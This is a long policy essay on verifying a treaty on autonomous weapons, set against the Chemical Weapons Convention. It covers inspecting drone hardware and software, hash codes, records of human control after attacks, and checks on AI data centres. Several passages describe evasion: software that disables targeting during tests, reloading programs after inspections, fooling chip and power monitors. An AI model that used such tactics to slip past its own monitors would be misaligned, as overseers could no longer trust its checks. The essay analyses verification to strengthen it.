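On 7 July 2023 the OPCW (2023) confirmed that parties had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, after the United States destroyed its final munition in Kentucky. By then OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. Japan is still destroying chemical weapons it abandoned in China, and had dealt with 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by the end of January 2026.

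Inspectors made 200 visits to chemical sites in 39 countries in 2025. Of these, 130 were to plants in the category for unlisted organic chemicals, so most of the OPCW's industry visits were to plants where the main worry is what the equipment could make. The OPCW planned 210 visits for 2026, but Arias warned in March that travel costs and security problems could prevent it from completing them.

The schedules have lagged behind the threats. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, which the schedules did not then list. In November 2019 the parties added Novichoks and some carbamate nerve agents to Schedule 1, which made them subject to declarations and inspections, as Costanzi Research explains. It was the first update in the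 treaty's history, according to ITV News' *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019). The change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The general purpose criterion already made the attack illegal, but before the change took effect no laboratory had to declare that it made Novichoks.

A state can hide a lot from inspectors who start from its own declaration, as Syria did. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared, and the chemicals it declared were removed from the country and destroyed. But Syria's government had not declared everything. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that 19 of 26 questions about the declaration were still open. Besides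 the 26 sites Syria had declared, more than 100 others may have been involved in the programme.

Inspectors made much faster progress after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities began to cooperate. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of the type used at Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In July the parties restored Syria's voting rights, which they had suspended in 2021 (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). Sabrina Dallafior, who succeeded Arias, said in November that OPCW teams had verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

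The inspectors had suspected gaps since 2014, partly because chemicals leave traces. In August 2025, for example, they sampled decaying barrels buried in the soil, and laboratories identified a chemical warfare agent and one of its breakdown products. But the inspectors did not find the bombs while Assad was in power.

### A purpose test for autonomy

A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy the general purpose criterion. Any component or software that lets a weapon select and attack targets without a person would then count as an autonomous weapon, unless the owner holds it for a permitted purpose and in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes might include farming, rescue work, research and defence against missiles.

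This wording would cover software that the drafters had not foreseen. It would also prevent a state from exempting a weapon just by declaring a harmless purpose, which was the concern behind the Geneva group's capability test. Copying the words "together or separately" would make clear that a limit applies to a guidance computer and a drone individually, as well as to the two combined.

Quantity is much weaker evidence of purpose for software than for chemicals. A researcher needs one copy of a target-finding program, and one copy is enough to equip 50,000 drones. The type of software is better evidence. A program trained to recognise tanks by their heat has no use on a farm, but a program that recognises vehicles in general has many civilian uses, including counting traffic.

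Armies would also have many lawful reasons to hold the software. Under most proposed limits on autonomous weapons, an army could keep target-recognition software to help pilots, shoot down missiles or steer a drone to a vehicle that a person has marked. By contrast, no party to the chemical treaty may keep poison for attacking an enemy, so a sarin-filled shell at a military base has no innocent explanation. The purpose test would work better with a complete ban, such as the one the Red Cross proposes on autonomous weapons aimed at people. Even then, a state could argue that its drones need to recognise people to avoid them.

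### A schedule of components and software

Drafters could also sort the parts of autonomous weapons into schedules by how useful they are for weapons and how common they are in civilian trade. The entries below are illustrative.

| Schedule | Chemical example | Possible entries for autonomous weapons | Civilian use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sulfur mustard | Seekers for military radar signals, and software that connects target recognition to a warhead's fuze | Almost none |
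| 2 | Thiodiglycol | Modules that lock a drone onto a moving object a person has marked | Some, such as filming sport |
| 3 | Thionyl chloride | Small AI computers, thermal cameras and autopilots | Very large |

Hardware entries would work much as chemical entries do. Inspectors can recognise a radar seeker, and its presence is hard to explain outside a weapons programme, so the Harpy, which carries one, would fit easily into Schedule 1.

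Software is harder to list because it has no equivalent of a chemical structure. A laboratory can test whether a sample is thiodiglycol, and a schedule can cover a family of compounds by describing the structure they share. Two programs that find vehicles may have no code in common, and retraining a program changes its file without necessarily changing what it does. A software entry would therefore have to describe a function, such as selecting targets without an operator, which would bring back the disputes over the meaning of "select" that a list is supposed to avoid.

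A schedule would also fall behind new software, as a list of drone models would. A broad purpose criterion would still ban new versions that serve a forbidden purpose, as it did the Novichoks, but inspectors would have no routine reason to look for them.

### A threshold for something that has no mass

A threshold for software would have to count copies or the devices that run them. If companies had to declare their work when they supplied more than 1,000 guidance kits a year, the rule would cover a contract like Auterion's for 33,000 kits. It would not cover a state whose own engineers wrote a program and copied it onto 33,000 ordinary computers, because no one would have supplied a kit.

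The calculation for the thiodiglycol plant works because each tonne that leaves reduces the plant's stock, so inspectors can compare what came in with what went out. A software company, by contrast, might start the year with one master copy, install 5,000 copies for an army and end the year with the same master copy. Its records would balance just as well if it had installed 50,000. The company could tie each copy to one computer with an activation code, as many software sellers do, which would create a count that inspectors could check. But the count would depend on the company's own server, and a state that writes its own software would have no reason to include the codes.

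Counting computers would again give inspectors a physical quantity to check, but a much less useful one. If a country's industry uses two million small AI computers a year in cars, cameras and robots, and its records are accurate to within one per cent, up to 20,000 computers could be unaccounted for, enough to equip a large force of drones. Errors in chemical records matter less because a militarily important stockpile of poison weighs hundreds or thousands of tonnes. A threshold low enough to detect 20,000 diverted computers would burden most of the country's electronics trade.

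The software could also disappear before a challenge inspection. Under the chemical treaty, a team may take up to 108 hours to reach the site after arriving in the country. In that time a state could wipe the software from thousands of drones, though it could not easily clean a mustard factory well enough for sampling to find nothing. Managed access would be another obstacle. It allows a state to log off computers, which protects unrelated secrets at a chemical plant but would hide the main evidence in a drone workshop.

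### Chips, factories, companies and customers

Several proposals for controlling military AI try to avoid these problems by regulating things and people that are easier to find than software. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a UNIDIR study of AI that supports military decisions, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) expect export controls on algorithms to be hard to enforce. They suggest controlling AI chips, the technology for making them or the cloud services that run on them. This suits strike drones less well than large models that need a data centre, because a program that recognises vehicles can run on a cheap chip also used in consumer products.

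A treaty could also require states to declare the places where weapons receive their software. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule, since its definition of a production facility includes places where workers fill munitions. Such a rule would cover the Harpy, which leaves its factory as a complete weapon, but it would miss small strike drones if soldiers load the software from a laptop near the front. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting the weapon itself, mainly the parts that control the use of force, so that inspectors do not have to find where the software came from.

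The duties the chemical treaty places on companies are perhaps its most attractive feature to copy. Companies supply most of the data in the declarations and open their plants to inspectors. Persi Paoli and colleagues also want industry to take a larger role in controlling military AI, because private companies now have much of the expertise. They favour technical standards and codes of conduct, and think a single treaty on military AI is unlikely in the near future. Neither they nor CSET proposes a full system of schedules and thresholds.

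Drone companies, however, have different incentives from chemical companies. A maker of ink solvents gains nothing if a customer turns its product into mustard gas, so it has good reason to report a suspicious order. A company that sells guidance software to its own defence ministry would be reporting its best customer to the government that customer is part of.

Customer checks are more promising where the buyer is abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention now allows trade in Schedule 2 chemicals only between parties. For its first three years it also allowed sales to other states, but the buyer's government had to certify the quantity, the use, and the end users' names and addresses, and promise not to pass the chemicals on. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest a related approach for AI, applying export controls to particular uses instead of the underlying technology. Sellers of guidance kits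 could ask for the same certificates. This would make it harder for armed groups to buy kits, which addresses the Red Cross's fear that autonomous weapons will spread to them. It would do little to enforce a cap on a state that employs its own programmers, because that state has no supplier to require a certificate.

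## Inspecting a weapon before it is used

Chemical inspectors can send a sample to a laboratory that identifies it. An inspector in a hangar of 500 small strike drones has a harder task. If the owner declares that every drone needs a pilot to choose its target, the inspector has to establish that none of them can attack without one.

Inspectors have told look-alike weapons apart before. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the two missiles carried different sets of warheads, so inspectors could distinguish them by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Checks like this work because trained experts can take a physical measurement and compare it with an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz find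 no equivalent yet for AI.

### What the hardware shows

The inspector can start with the outside of the drone, using a camera, a tape measure and the owner's declaration. This is enough in some cases, since a Harpy can be identified by its radar seeker. The outside may also show whether a drone is armed. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists bomb bays, machine guns and hard points, which are mountings for weapons. It can be hard to tell whether a small drone is armed, since soldiers can strap a warhead to a commercial quadcopter shortly before a flight. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist who studies disarmament, thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be best for verification, but that it is too late for one because around 40 countries already own armed drones.

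An inspector who opens a weapon's casing can see its processors. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), the CSET study that proposed inspecting the parts of a weapon that control force, suggests looking for AI chips. These chips do many simple calculations at once, which suits neural networks, the programs behind most image recognition. If the firing system contains no such chip and isn't connected to a part that does, AI probably doesn't control it. The owner reveals few secrets because the inspector sees the components but not the code.

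Mittelsteadt calls searching a weapon for AI chips a blunt method and recommends it only as a first pass. A weapon without an AI chip may still run AI, because an ordinary processor can do so more slowly and may be fast enough for a small drone. Finding an AI chip also proves little, because a drone with terminal guidance may carry one too. Nor does autonomy require an AI chip. The Phalanx was choosing its own targets decades before such chips existed, so the search could clear one of the most clearly autonomous weapons in service.

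Inspectors can sometimes rule out autonomy by checking a weapon's sensors. A munition that has satellite navigation but no camera or seeker can fly to coordinates but cannot search for a target. This check can't rule out autonomy in strike drones, because they carry a camera for the pilot.

### Who can send the command to attack

An inspector could also look for evidence in the control link, but a drone with a receiver may still be able to attack without orders. The inspector has to find out whether anything other than the pilot's signal can set off an attack.

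Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors need to see only those of a drone's subsystems, such as navigation, communications and firing, that are involved in the use of force. Many experts have assumed that inspectors need to see all of a weapon's code, because any part they did not see could hide the program that controls it. Under Mittelsteadt's proposal, the owner would open the relevant subsystems as "verification zones" and keep the rest, including the operating system, closed as "quarantine zones". Inspectors would assume that AI runs in every closed zone and trace where the firing system's commands come from. The drone passes if commands to fire can come only from an open zone that carries the pilot's orders, and fails if a closed zone can send one.

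Engineers could separate the zones by not wiring them together. They could also install a checkpoint, a short program that accepts commands only from approved sources. A checkpoint might let navigation software pass a target's coordinates to the firing system but block a command to fire.

Inspecting only the attack software would suit a large drone that carries missiles, because launching a missile takes a distinct command. A small strike drone attacks by flying into its target, so the same software steers it and carries out the attack, and an inspector would have to examine both functions. A designer could require the pilot to arm the warhead, but the pilot could do that just after take-off and let the software choose a vehicle to attack.

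On a large drone, the checkpoint proves that a person approved the attack but not that the person chose the target, because software may have supplied the coordinates. The inspector would also have to examine the ground station, since a computer there could send the same command as a pilot. Mittelsteadt accepts that many current weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way, and expects states to introduce separable designs gradually as they develop new weapons.

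### Reading the software and watching it fly

A full software review would need the source code, any trained neural networks and a way to confirm that the drones run the same program. The inspector could compile the code into a program the drone can run and compare it with the files on a sample of drones.

Ordinary code contains rules that a programmer can follow, such as "do not dive unless the pilot has marked a target". A neural network is a large set of numbers adjusted during training, and reading them does not reveal what the network will do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out from the network's internal structure, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the field's methods cannot yet produce evidence that AI experts would universally accept. An inspector could often avoid this difficulty by checking whether ordinary code prevents the network's output from steering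 the drone until the pilot has marked a target. If it does, the inspector may not need to know how the network recognises a tank. This works only if the recognition and steering programs are separate, and a designer could train a single network to do both.

A live demonstration lets an inspector test a weapon without reading its code. The owner could fly a drone over a test range with parked vehicles and cut the radio link. If the drone dives on a vehicle that nobody has marked as a target, the inspector has proof that it can attack on its own. If it lands or circles, the inspector learns only that it did not attack that day, with that program and those settings.

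Software can also behave differently during a test than in use. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. A drone's computer has the drone's position and the date, so a programmer could disable the search for targets over the test range. More flights would not solve this, because three hundred flights without an attack can show that a random fault is rare but cannot rule out a function that is switched off during tests.

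Altmann also wants states to admit observers to military manoeuvres. Manoeuvres may reveal more than a staged test, because an army that plans to rely on autonomous drones has to practise with them. If one pilot regularly launched 40 drones at separate targets, observers would have good reason to ask whether the drones were choosing their own targets.

### After the inspectors leave

Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. The same vehicle can work under remote control or autonomously, and the owner can load a different program soon after the inspection, so even a perfect review describes the drone only as it was that day.

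Scharre and Lamberth also point out that a state can update software across a whole force much more easily than build missiles or uranium enrichment plants. If a technician needs ten minutes for each drone, 100 technicians could convert 50,000 drones in just over ten eight-hour days.

Random sampling can catch a state that already has the software on its drones. If 10 per cent of the 50,000 drones carried a forbidden program, inspectors who examined 60 at random would have a 99.8 per cent chance of finding at least one. They would find none if the state installed the program only after they had left.

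Mittelsteadt proposes several ways to detect such a change, including hash codes. A hash code is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same code, even a tiny alteration gives a completely different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. In Mittelsteadt's example, the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis become a string of 64 characters. Inspectors could record the hash code of a drone's approved software and calculate it again on the next visit, without keeping a copy of the software.

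A matching hash code proves that the file is unchanged, but the owner could store the approved file on one memory chip and fly the drone with software from another. The owner could also restore the approved software before each visit. Legitimate updates would also change the hash code, so every software repair or new defence against jamming would require another review. Mittelsteadt suggests a device that broadcasts the hash code between visits, but few armies would want their drones to transmit extra signals near the front, where an enemy could use them to locate the drones.

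Another proposal uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that electronics emit when they run a program. A sensor on the drone would record the normal pattern and alert inspectors if the pattern changed, without reading any code. Mittelsteadt cites research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which this method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time. That research concerned software added by an intruder, but treaty inspectors would need to detect changes made by the drone's owner, who could shield or remove the sensor. Ageing chips, power lines and radar jammers also alter the signal. If these caused a false alarm in one drone in a hundred, a fleet of 50,000 would produce 500.

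### Making conversion difficult

Scharre and Lamberth suggest that engineers might build a weapon's limits into its hardware, where an update cannot change them. One way is to use a computer that runs only programs with an approved digital signature. Whether this limits the weapon depends on who controls the signing key, because an owner who holds it can approve an autonomous program. If an international body held the key instead, an army would need outside permission to fix a software fault during a war, which hardly any government would accept.

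*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), recommends research into features that stop people from reprogramming weapons. According to the chapter, the United States shared the technology for permissive action links with the Soviet Union in the 1970s. These links prevent nuclear weapons from being armed without authorisation. The commission was unsure whether an equivalent for AI was possible.

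These links protect a weapon from people its owner does not trust, such as thieves or rogue officers, so the owner wants them to work. A treaty would need a lock that restrains the owner, who has the weapon, the engineers and plenty of time. On a small drone, the owner could simply replace the computer. Such a lock looks more promising on a large missile with sealed electronics, because replacing them would take a workshop and might leave traces an inspector could find.

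### Whether partial checks are enough

The commission concluded that compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons "could not be verified". Foreign inspectors would need access at short notice to the code in suspect weapons, and the commission expected states to refuse because this would make their systems less secure. It still urged the US Departments of Defense and Energy to develop methods of verification, and left open limits on specific technologies if states could check compliance.

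The commission also opposed a ban for reasons unrelated to inspection. States had not agreed on a definition, and the commission expected Russia and China to make empty commitments. Altmann warns that opponents of arms control have sometimes used verification as a pretext. This warning does not undermine the commission's technical judgement, because Altmann, who supports a ban, also rejects advance inspection as a way to prove compliance and proposes checking secure records after attacks instead.

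The commission goes too far, however, in saying that states have no feasible way to show each other whether specific weapons are autonomous. A state can prove that a weapon is autonomous by letting it attack alone on a test range, but it cannot prove that a weapon lacks this ability. Inspectors could therefore confirm a declared stock of Harpies but could not rule out autonomy in a hangar full of strike drones.

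Mittelsteadt uses Nitze's standard rather than expecting certainty, but argues that a check that falls short of that standard can still discourage cheating, because cheaters cannot be sure of escaping detection. This argument is persuasive when a state keeps forbidden software on its drones all year and faces surprise inspections. It is much less persuasive when a state keeps the software in a safe and plans to load it in a crisis, because inspectors would find nothing on the drones before then.

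Scharre and Lamberth are more cautious about inspecting software, which they call a weak solution unless states can solve the problem of fast updates. They see possibilities in limits on visible physical features and in rules about behaviour that other states can observe. For example, states could agree on how uncrewed warships should act near other vessels, and each could write its own software to comply. Such rules do not help with target selection, because an observer who sees a drone hit a truck cannot tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

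The case for partial checks is strongest for large, expensive weapons. A state might own 60 large armed drones at a few known bases. Inspectors could examine the firing system of every one, and rivals could watch the bases by satellite for signs of unusual work. Converting all 60 undetected would probably matter less in a war than converting 50,000 small drones, so it might fall below Nitze's threshold.

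### What else an inspection reveals

A state can have good reasons to refuse an inspection even if it is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that any deal needs enough transparency to reveal cheating, but not so much that inspection helps a rival win a war. If no level of access meets both conditions, the states cannot make a deal, however much money it would save them.

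Their model has one state that may secretly invest in weapons and another that watches it. In each round an investment succeeds with probability λ, and the watcher detects it through monitoring with probability τ. A successful investment becomes known at once because the new weapons are visible. The watcher therefore learns of the cheating in a given round with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). A deal without inspections holds if

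δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the value that both states gain by avoiding an arms race or war, G is what the new weapons would be worth to the cheater compared with being caught, k is the cost of the investment, and δ is the weight the states give to the next round. The left side is the expected loss from exposure, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose that λ is 10 per cent and that spies and satellites give a τ of 5 per cent. The chance of exposure in a round is then 14.5 per cent. Inspections that raised τ to 60 per cent would increase that chance to 64 per cent and make cheating far less attractive. But inspections also reduce what the inspected state can expect from a war, because its rival learns where its forces are weak. In the model, this can leave the inspected state worse off than it would be with no deal.

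Software makes the problem worse because nobody can see that a conversion has succeeded, which lowers the chance of exposure in the example without inspections from 14.5 to 5 per cent. The cost k is also small, since the state already owns the drones.

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on historical cases and find that Iraq obstructed weapons inspections after the 1991 Gulf War even though it had nothing to hide, because it feared that the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which foreign spies could count without inspections.

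A drone inspection would be especially revealing, because the information that shows whether the drone can attack on its own also shows how to defeat it. An inspector who studies the target-recognition program may learn which camouflage confuses it. An inspector who traces the control link can learn which radio frequencies to jam, and testing what happens when the link fails reveals whether jamming is worthwhile. Mittelsteadt's closed zones would protect the fuel system and other secrets, but the most sensitive code would be in the part inspectors need to open.

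Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine 24 weapon technologies and explain why some suffer more from this problem than others. They consider how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. The prospects for a treaty are worst when the uses look alike and the technology is widely used, because states then need intrusive inspections that would expose much else. They place drones since 2006 in this "dead zone", along with cyber weapons, motor vehicles, and modern biotechnology and space technology. Inspecting one type of drone can reveal weaknesses in others, and visiting a civilian drone factory shows how many military drones it could build in a war.

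The closest parallel is the failure of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the US Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused because they did not intend to use it as one, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that intention. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections intrusive enough to settle such questions could create an unacceptable risk.

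Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states reach arms control agreements, and with only five technologies in the dead zone, they cannot fully separate technology's effect from that of military demand. Their test is about telling military uses from civilian ones, but a limit on autonomy would require inspectors to tell apart two military uses of the same drone. That is probably harder, because a drone's warhead and markings can show that it is military but not whether it is autonomous.

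### Checks designed for data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements concerns the large computer systems that train and run the most capable models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent ways to check such systems:

1. Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
2. Taps on the cables between chips could intercept the data they exchange.
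3. Sensors could measure power use, which inspectors would compare with the work the owner has declared.
4. Whistleblowers could report violations.
5. Inspectors could interview staff.
6. Intelligence agencies could look for hidden activity.

Baker and colleagues designed these checks for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The checks on chips, cables and power could probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress. Even in a data centre, permitted and prohibited computation leave no physical trace that an inspector could use to tell them apart, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025). The paper contrasts this with nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is.

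Other proposals depend on the same concentration of hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have states gather their AI chips in central sites under international verification. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would combine data from the chips, records from cloud companies, audits of major data centres, and challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a limit on computing power.

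These methods do not transfer well to small weapons. An engineer can use a single workstation to train a program to recognise vehicles, which is far below any threshold for large-scale computing. The finished program runs on one small computer in each drone, so there are no cables between thousands of chips for an inspector to tap. The motors use much more power than the computer, so a power sensor on the battery would be a poor guide to what the computer is doing. States also could not keep drones at a few monitored sites during a war in which they use thousands every day.

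Chip security features carry over only partly to drones. A drone's computer can also refuse unsigned programs, but the owner can replace the computer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers inspections of military factories highly feasible within two to four years, with political will and privacy as the main obstacles. However, it refers to inspections for powerful new weapons, such as new weapons of mass destruction, and at a drone factory inspectors could do little more than count airframes.

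The checks that rely on people carry over best. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively simple and well precedented, although their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 100 technicians knew that they were installing forbidden software and each had a 1 per cent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one would is about 63 per cent. If the state instead had five programmers hide the function in a routine update, the chance would fall to about 5 per cent. But soldiers cannot train to use their drones' ability to find targets alone unless they know about it, so a state that wants to rely on it in war would have to tell many more people.

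## Checking records of human control after an attack

A drone's owner can change its software soon after inspectors leave, so inspections can't guarantee how the drone will choose targets in battle. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed checking attacks afterwards instead. States would record every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and an international body would later examine some of the records. They wrote the paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics who want limits on military robots. Altmann published an updated version in 2024.

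The proposed treaty would require an accountable person to select the target and decide to attack each time a robotic weapon uses force. It would still allow remotely operated weapons, and it could exempt defences such as the Phalanx if people supervise them and have too little time to react. Inspectors would only have to find out whether a person gave the order for a particular attack, not what the weapon can do.

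### What the console and the weapon record

Suppose a pilot at a ground station marks a truck on the screen at 14:03:07 and gives the order to fire at 14:03:12. A large drone launches a missile one second later. The scheme would then work as follows:

1. The console saves the video and other data that the pilot saw, the commands it received, and a camera view that includes the pilot's hands on the controls. It also saves codes that identify the pilot and the responsible commander. Each of them might carry their code on a physical key, without which the weapon would not work.
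2. A recorder at the console takes the part of this data that covers the selection and the order, and calculates its hash code, the short string that changes if anyone alters the file. It stores the code with the time of the order, 14:03:12. Gubrud and Altmann call this pair a "use of force identifier". They call the recorder a glass box because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open for everyone to examine.
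3. A glass box on the drone detects the launch. It stores the time, 14:03:13, and a hash code of the drone's own data.
4. The console sends its identifier over the radio link to the drone, and the drone's glass box stores that too.
5. The state keeps the original recordings. Inspectors from the treaty body visit from time to time, check that the glass boxes work and copy the codes. In the 2024 version, the body could also download them from a national server over a secure channel.
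6. Months later, when the information no longer matters for the fighting, the treaty body asks for the original recordings. It calculates their hash codes again and compares them with the codes it already holds.

If the codes match, the state has not altered the recordings since the glass boxes sealed them. The two times show whether the order could have caused the launch. If the drone's glass box had recorded a launch at 14:03:11, the missile would have left one second before the pilot's order. The identifier stored on the drone shows that the drone was in contact with that console. The clocks must agree to within a fraction of a second, or attacks that a pilot did order would look suspicious.

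The time stamps in a stolen database would show how many attacks a state makes and at what hours, which an enemy would like to know. Gubrud and Altmann argue that a thief would get only gibberish, but this is true only of the hash codes.

In the 2013 version, the treaty body could ask for a recording when it had enough evidence to suspect a breach. Altmann later added random selection, which deters cheating better because a state cannot predict which recordings it will have to hand over.

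### Weapons that explode on their targets

A small strike drone destroys itself in the attack, along with any recorder on board. Altmann proposes that such drones send their data to the control station immediately before the attack. The station would store the data and calculate both hash codes. A pilot who steers a drone into a vehicle already receives its video until the last moment, so the station would have a nearly complete record without extra equipment on the drone.

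The drawback is that the weapon no longer provides independent evidence. Inspectors can compare glass boxes in two places when a drone is reusable, but both codes for an expendable drone come from a station that the owner controls. The owner could feed simulated video into the station while software chose the real target elsewhere. Investigators might expose this by comparing the recording with photographs of the place the drone hit, but only if they knew which explosion to look at. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for weapons that destroy themselves still need work.

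### How many records to check

The treaty body could not examine every attack, but a random sample might be enough. Suppose a share f of the recorded attacks broke the rule and the body checks n of them. Each record has a probability of 1 − f of being lawful, so all n are lawful with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of attacks that broke the rule | 60 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks |
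|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 10% | 26% |
| 1% | 45% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 99% | Almost 100% |

The formula does not include the total number of attacks. As long as the sample is a small part of that total, 100 checks give a 63 per cent chance of catching a 1 per cent breach, whether the state made 10,000 attacks or a million. But the harm that could go unnoticed grows with the total, because a 1 per cent breach is 100 attacks in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

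The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every breach they see. If they recognise only one in five, a 5 per cent breach rate is as hard to detect as a 1 per cent rate would be for perfect reviewers. The chance of detecting it with 60 checks falls from 95 to 45 per cent.

A state could also claim that it had lost an inconvenient recording. Fires do destroy control stations in wars, so some claims would be true. But the treaty body would still hold its hash code and know which recording was missing. The treaty could set an allowance for losses and treat any further missing recordings as breaches.

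Random sampling is little help to an investigator examining one particular strike. The investigator would need the right to request the recording of that strike.

### Ways around the record

The sample can include only recorded attacks. A state could cheat by using unregistered drones, which would leave no codes in the database. Gubrud and Altmann proposed requiring states to register every remotely operated weapon. They also expected powerful autonomous weapons to need development and testing on a scale that would be hard to hide.

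That expectation suits large weapons better than small drones. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the Molniya, a cheap Russian strike drone, as an example of how small drones develop. Civilian engineers and volunteers experiment at "garage" level, and the state pays for mass production only after a design has worked in battle.

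Even an investigator who found the wreckage of an unregistered drone would struggle to show that a record was missing, because the identifier includes a time but not a location. An army that made 10,000 drone attacks a day would make one about every nine seconds, so some identifier would fit almost any explosion. Drafters could add a registration number to each identifier and require makers to stamp it on several parts of the drone. A drone without a number would then be suspect, but its owner could still deny having launched it, so this change would not resolve the objection about unregistered weapons.

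Blind approval is a smaller problem, because the recording shows how long the pilot looked and what was on the screen. Reviewers would quickly notice a pilot who approved thirty attacks in ten seconds. Similar recordings could have settled the dispute over how much time Lavender's operators spent on each target.

Recordings cannot show whether a pilot who looked at the screen for a full minute was thinking about the target. Gubrud and Altmann propose a strict standard, under which the commander would need enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. A software label identifying an object as a tank would not be enough. The operator might also have to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to fire. Reviewers could check the two actions but would still need a rule on how much time and information a decision requires, which is already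 disputed in the debate over human control.

Jamming is a more serious problem for the scheme. Suppose a pilot marks a truck at 14:03:07, a jammer cuts the link at 14:03:10, and terminal guidance steers the drone to an impact at 14:03:20. The station has a good record of the pilot's choice but no record of the last ten seconds. If the software switched from the truck to a bus beside it, the record would be the same. This problem remains for radio-controlled drones, but drones that trail a fibre-optic cable avoid it because radio jamming does not affect the cable.

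Pilots reuse their control stations, so inspectors would have to examine far fewer stations than expendable drones, even if drone production grows as planned. A draft Russian strategy aims for a yearly output of about 130,000 uncrewed aircraft by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035, according to CSIS. At 10,000 attacks a day, the codes and times would take up about two megabytes a day. If each recording took up 100 megabytes, the state would have to store one terabyte a day, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. If reviewers needed two hours for each recording, five of them could examine 300 in three weeks. Registering the drones would be much more work than checking these records.

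### Altmann's signs of cheating

Altmann names two signs that could raise suspicion about an attack and justify a request for recordings. One is a battlefield reaction that seems too fast for a person. The other is a swarm attack with so many independent groups of drones that the state would have needed an unrealistic number of operators.

Reaction time can help show whether a person controlled a weapon that relies on speed. If a launcher drives out of a shed and a drone fires at it a fifth of a second later, a remote pilot can hardly have given the order. A state could hide this by programming a delay of several seconds, but the weapon would lose some of the speed that makes autonomy attractive. Reaction time is of little help with a slow drone looking for parked vehicles, since nobody can tell from outside whether a pilot or a program took half a minute to choose.

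Counting operators can expose autonomous attacks only when the swarm is very large. In a video from STM (2025), the Turkish company that makes the Kargu loitering munition, six Kargus detect a mock vehicle and a group of people, then automatically split into two groups of three. Two pilots could easily control two groups, so the attack would not look suspicious to an observer. An attack on 20 targets at once would look more suspicious, but a large army could claim to have 20 pilots on duty. CSIS reports that Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, including those doing civilian work.

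Altmann also suggests collecting witness statements and searching the internet for evidence. These sources could show where and when an attack took place, which would help the treaty body choose which recordings to request. But if no recording was made, neither these sources nor Altmann's two signs can replace it.

### Whether anyone has tried it

Altmann and Gubrud first described their scheme in 2013, and Gubrud presented it to the UN's advisory board on disarmament in 2014. It was still a concept in 2024, when Altmann wrote that it needed further research, development and testing, and that researchers should systematically study ways to cheat it. It is unclear whether anyone has tested it since.

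Most of the parts already exist. Armed forces routinely record remotely controlled attacks, and software for hash codes is widely used. Altmann considers the extra cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining the weapons. This is plausible for large drones, but a glass box could add noticeably to the price of a small one. That is another reason to keep the recorders at the control station.

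Computer scientists could start with simulations, but tests with real weapons would need governments' involvement. Altmann suggests following the example of the United Kingdom and Norway, which practised ways to check the dismantling of nuclear warheads without revealing their design. States could also begin before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes and confirming that recordings are genuine. A state that expected false accusations would have a reason to take part.

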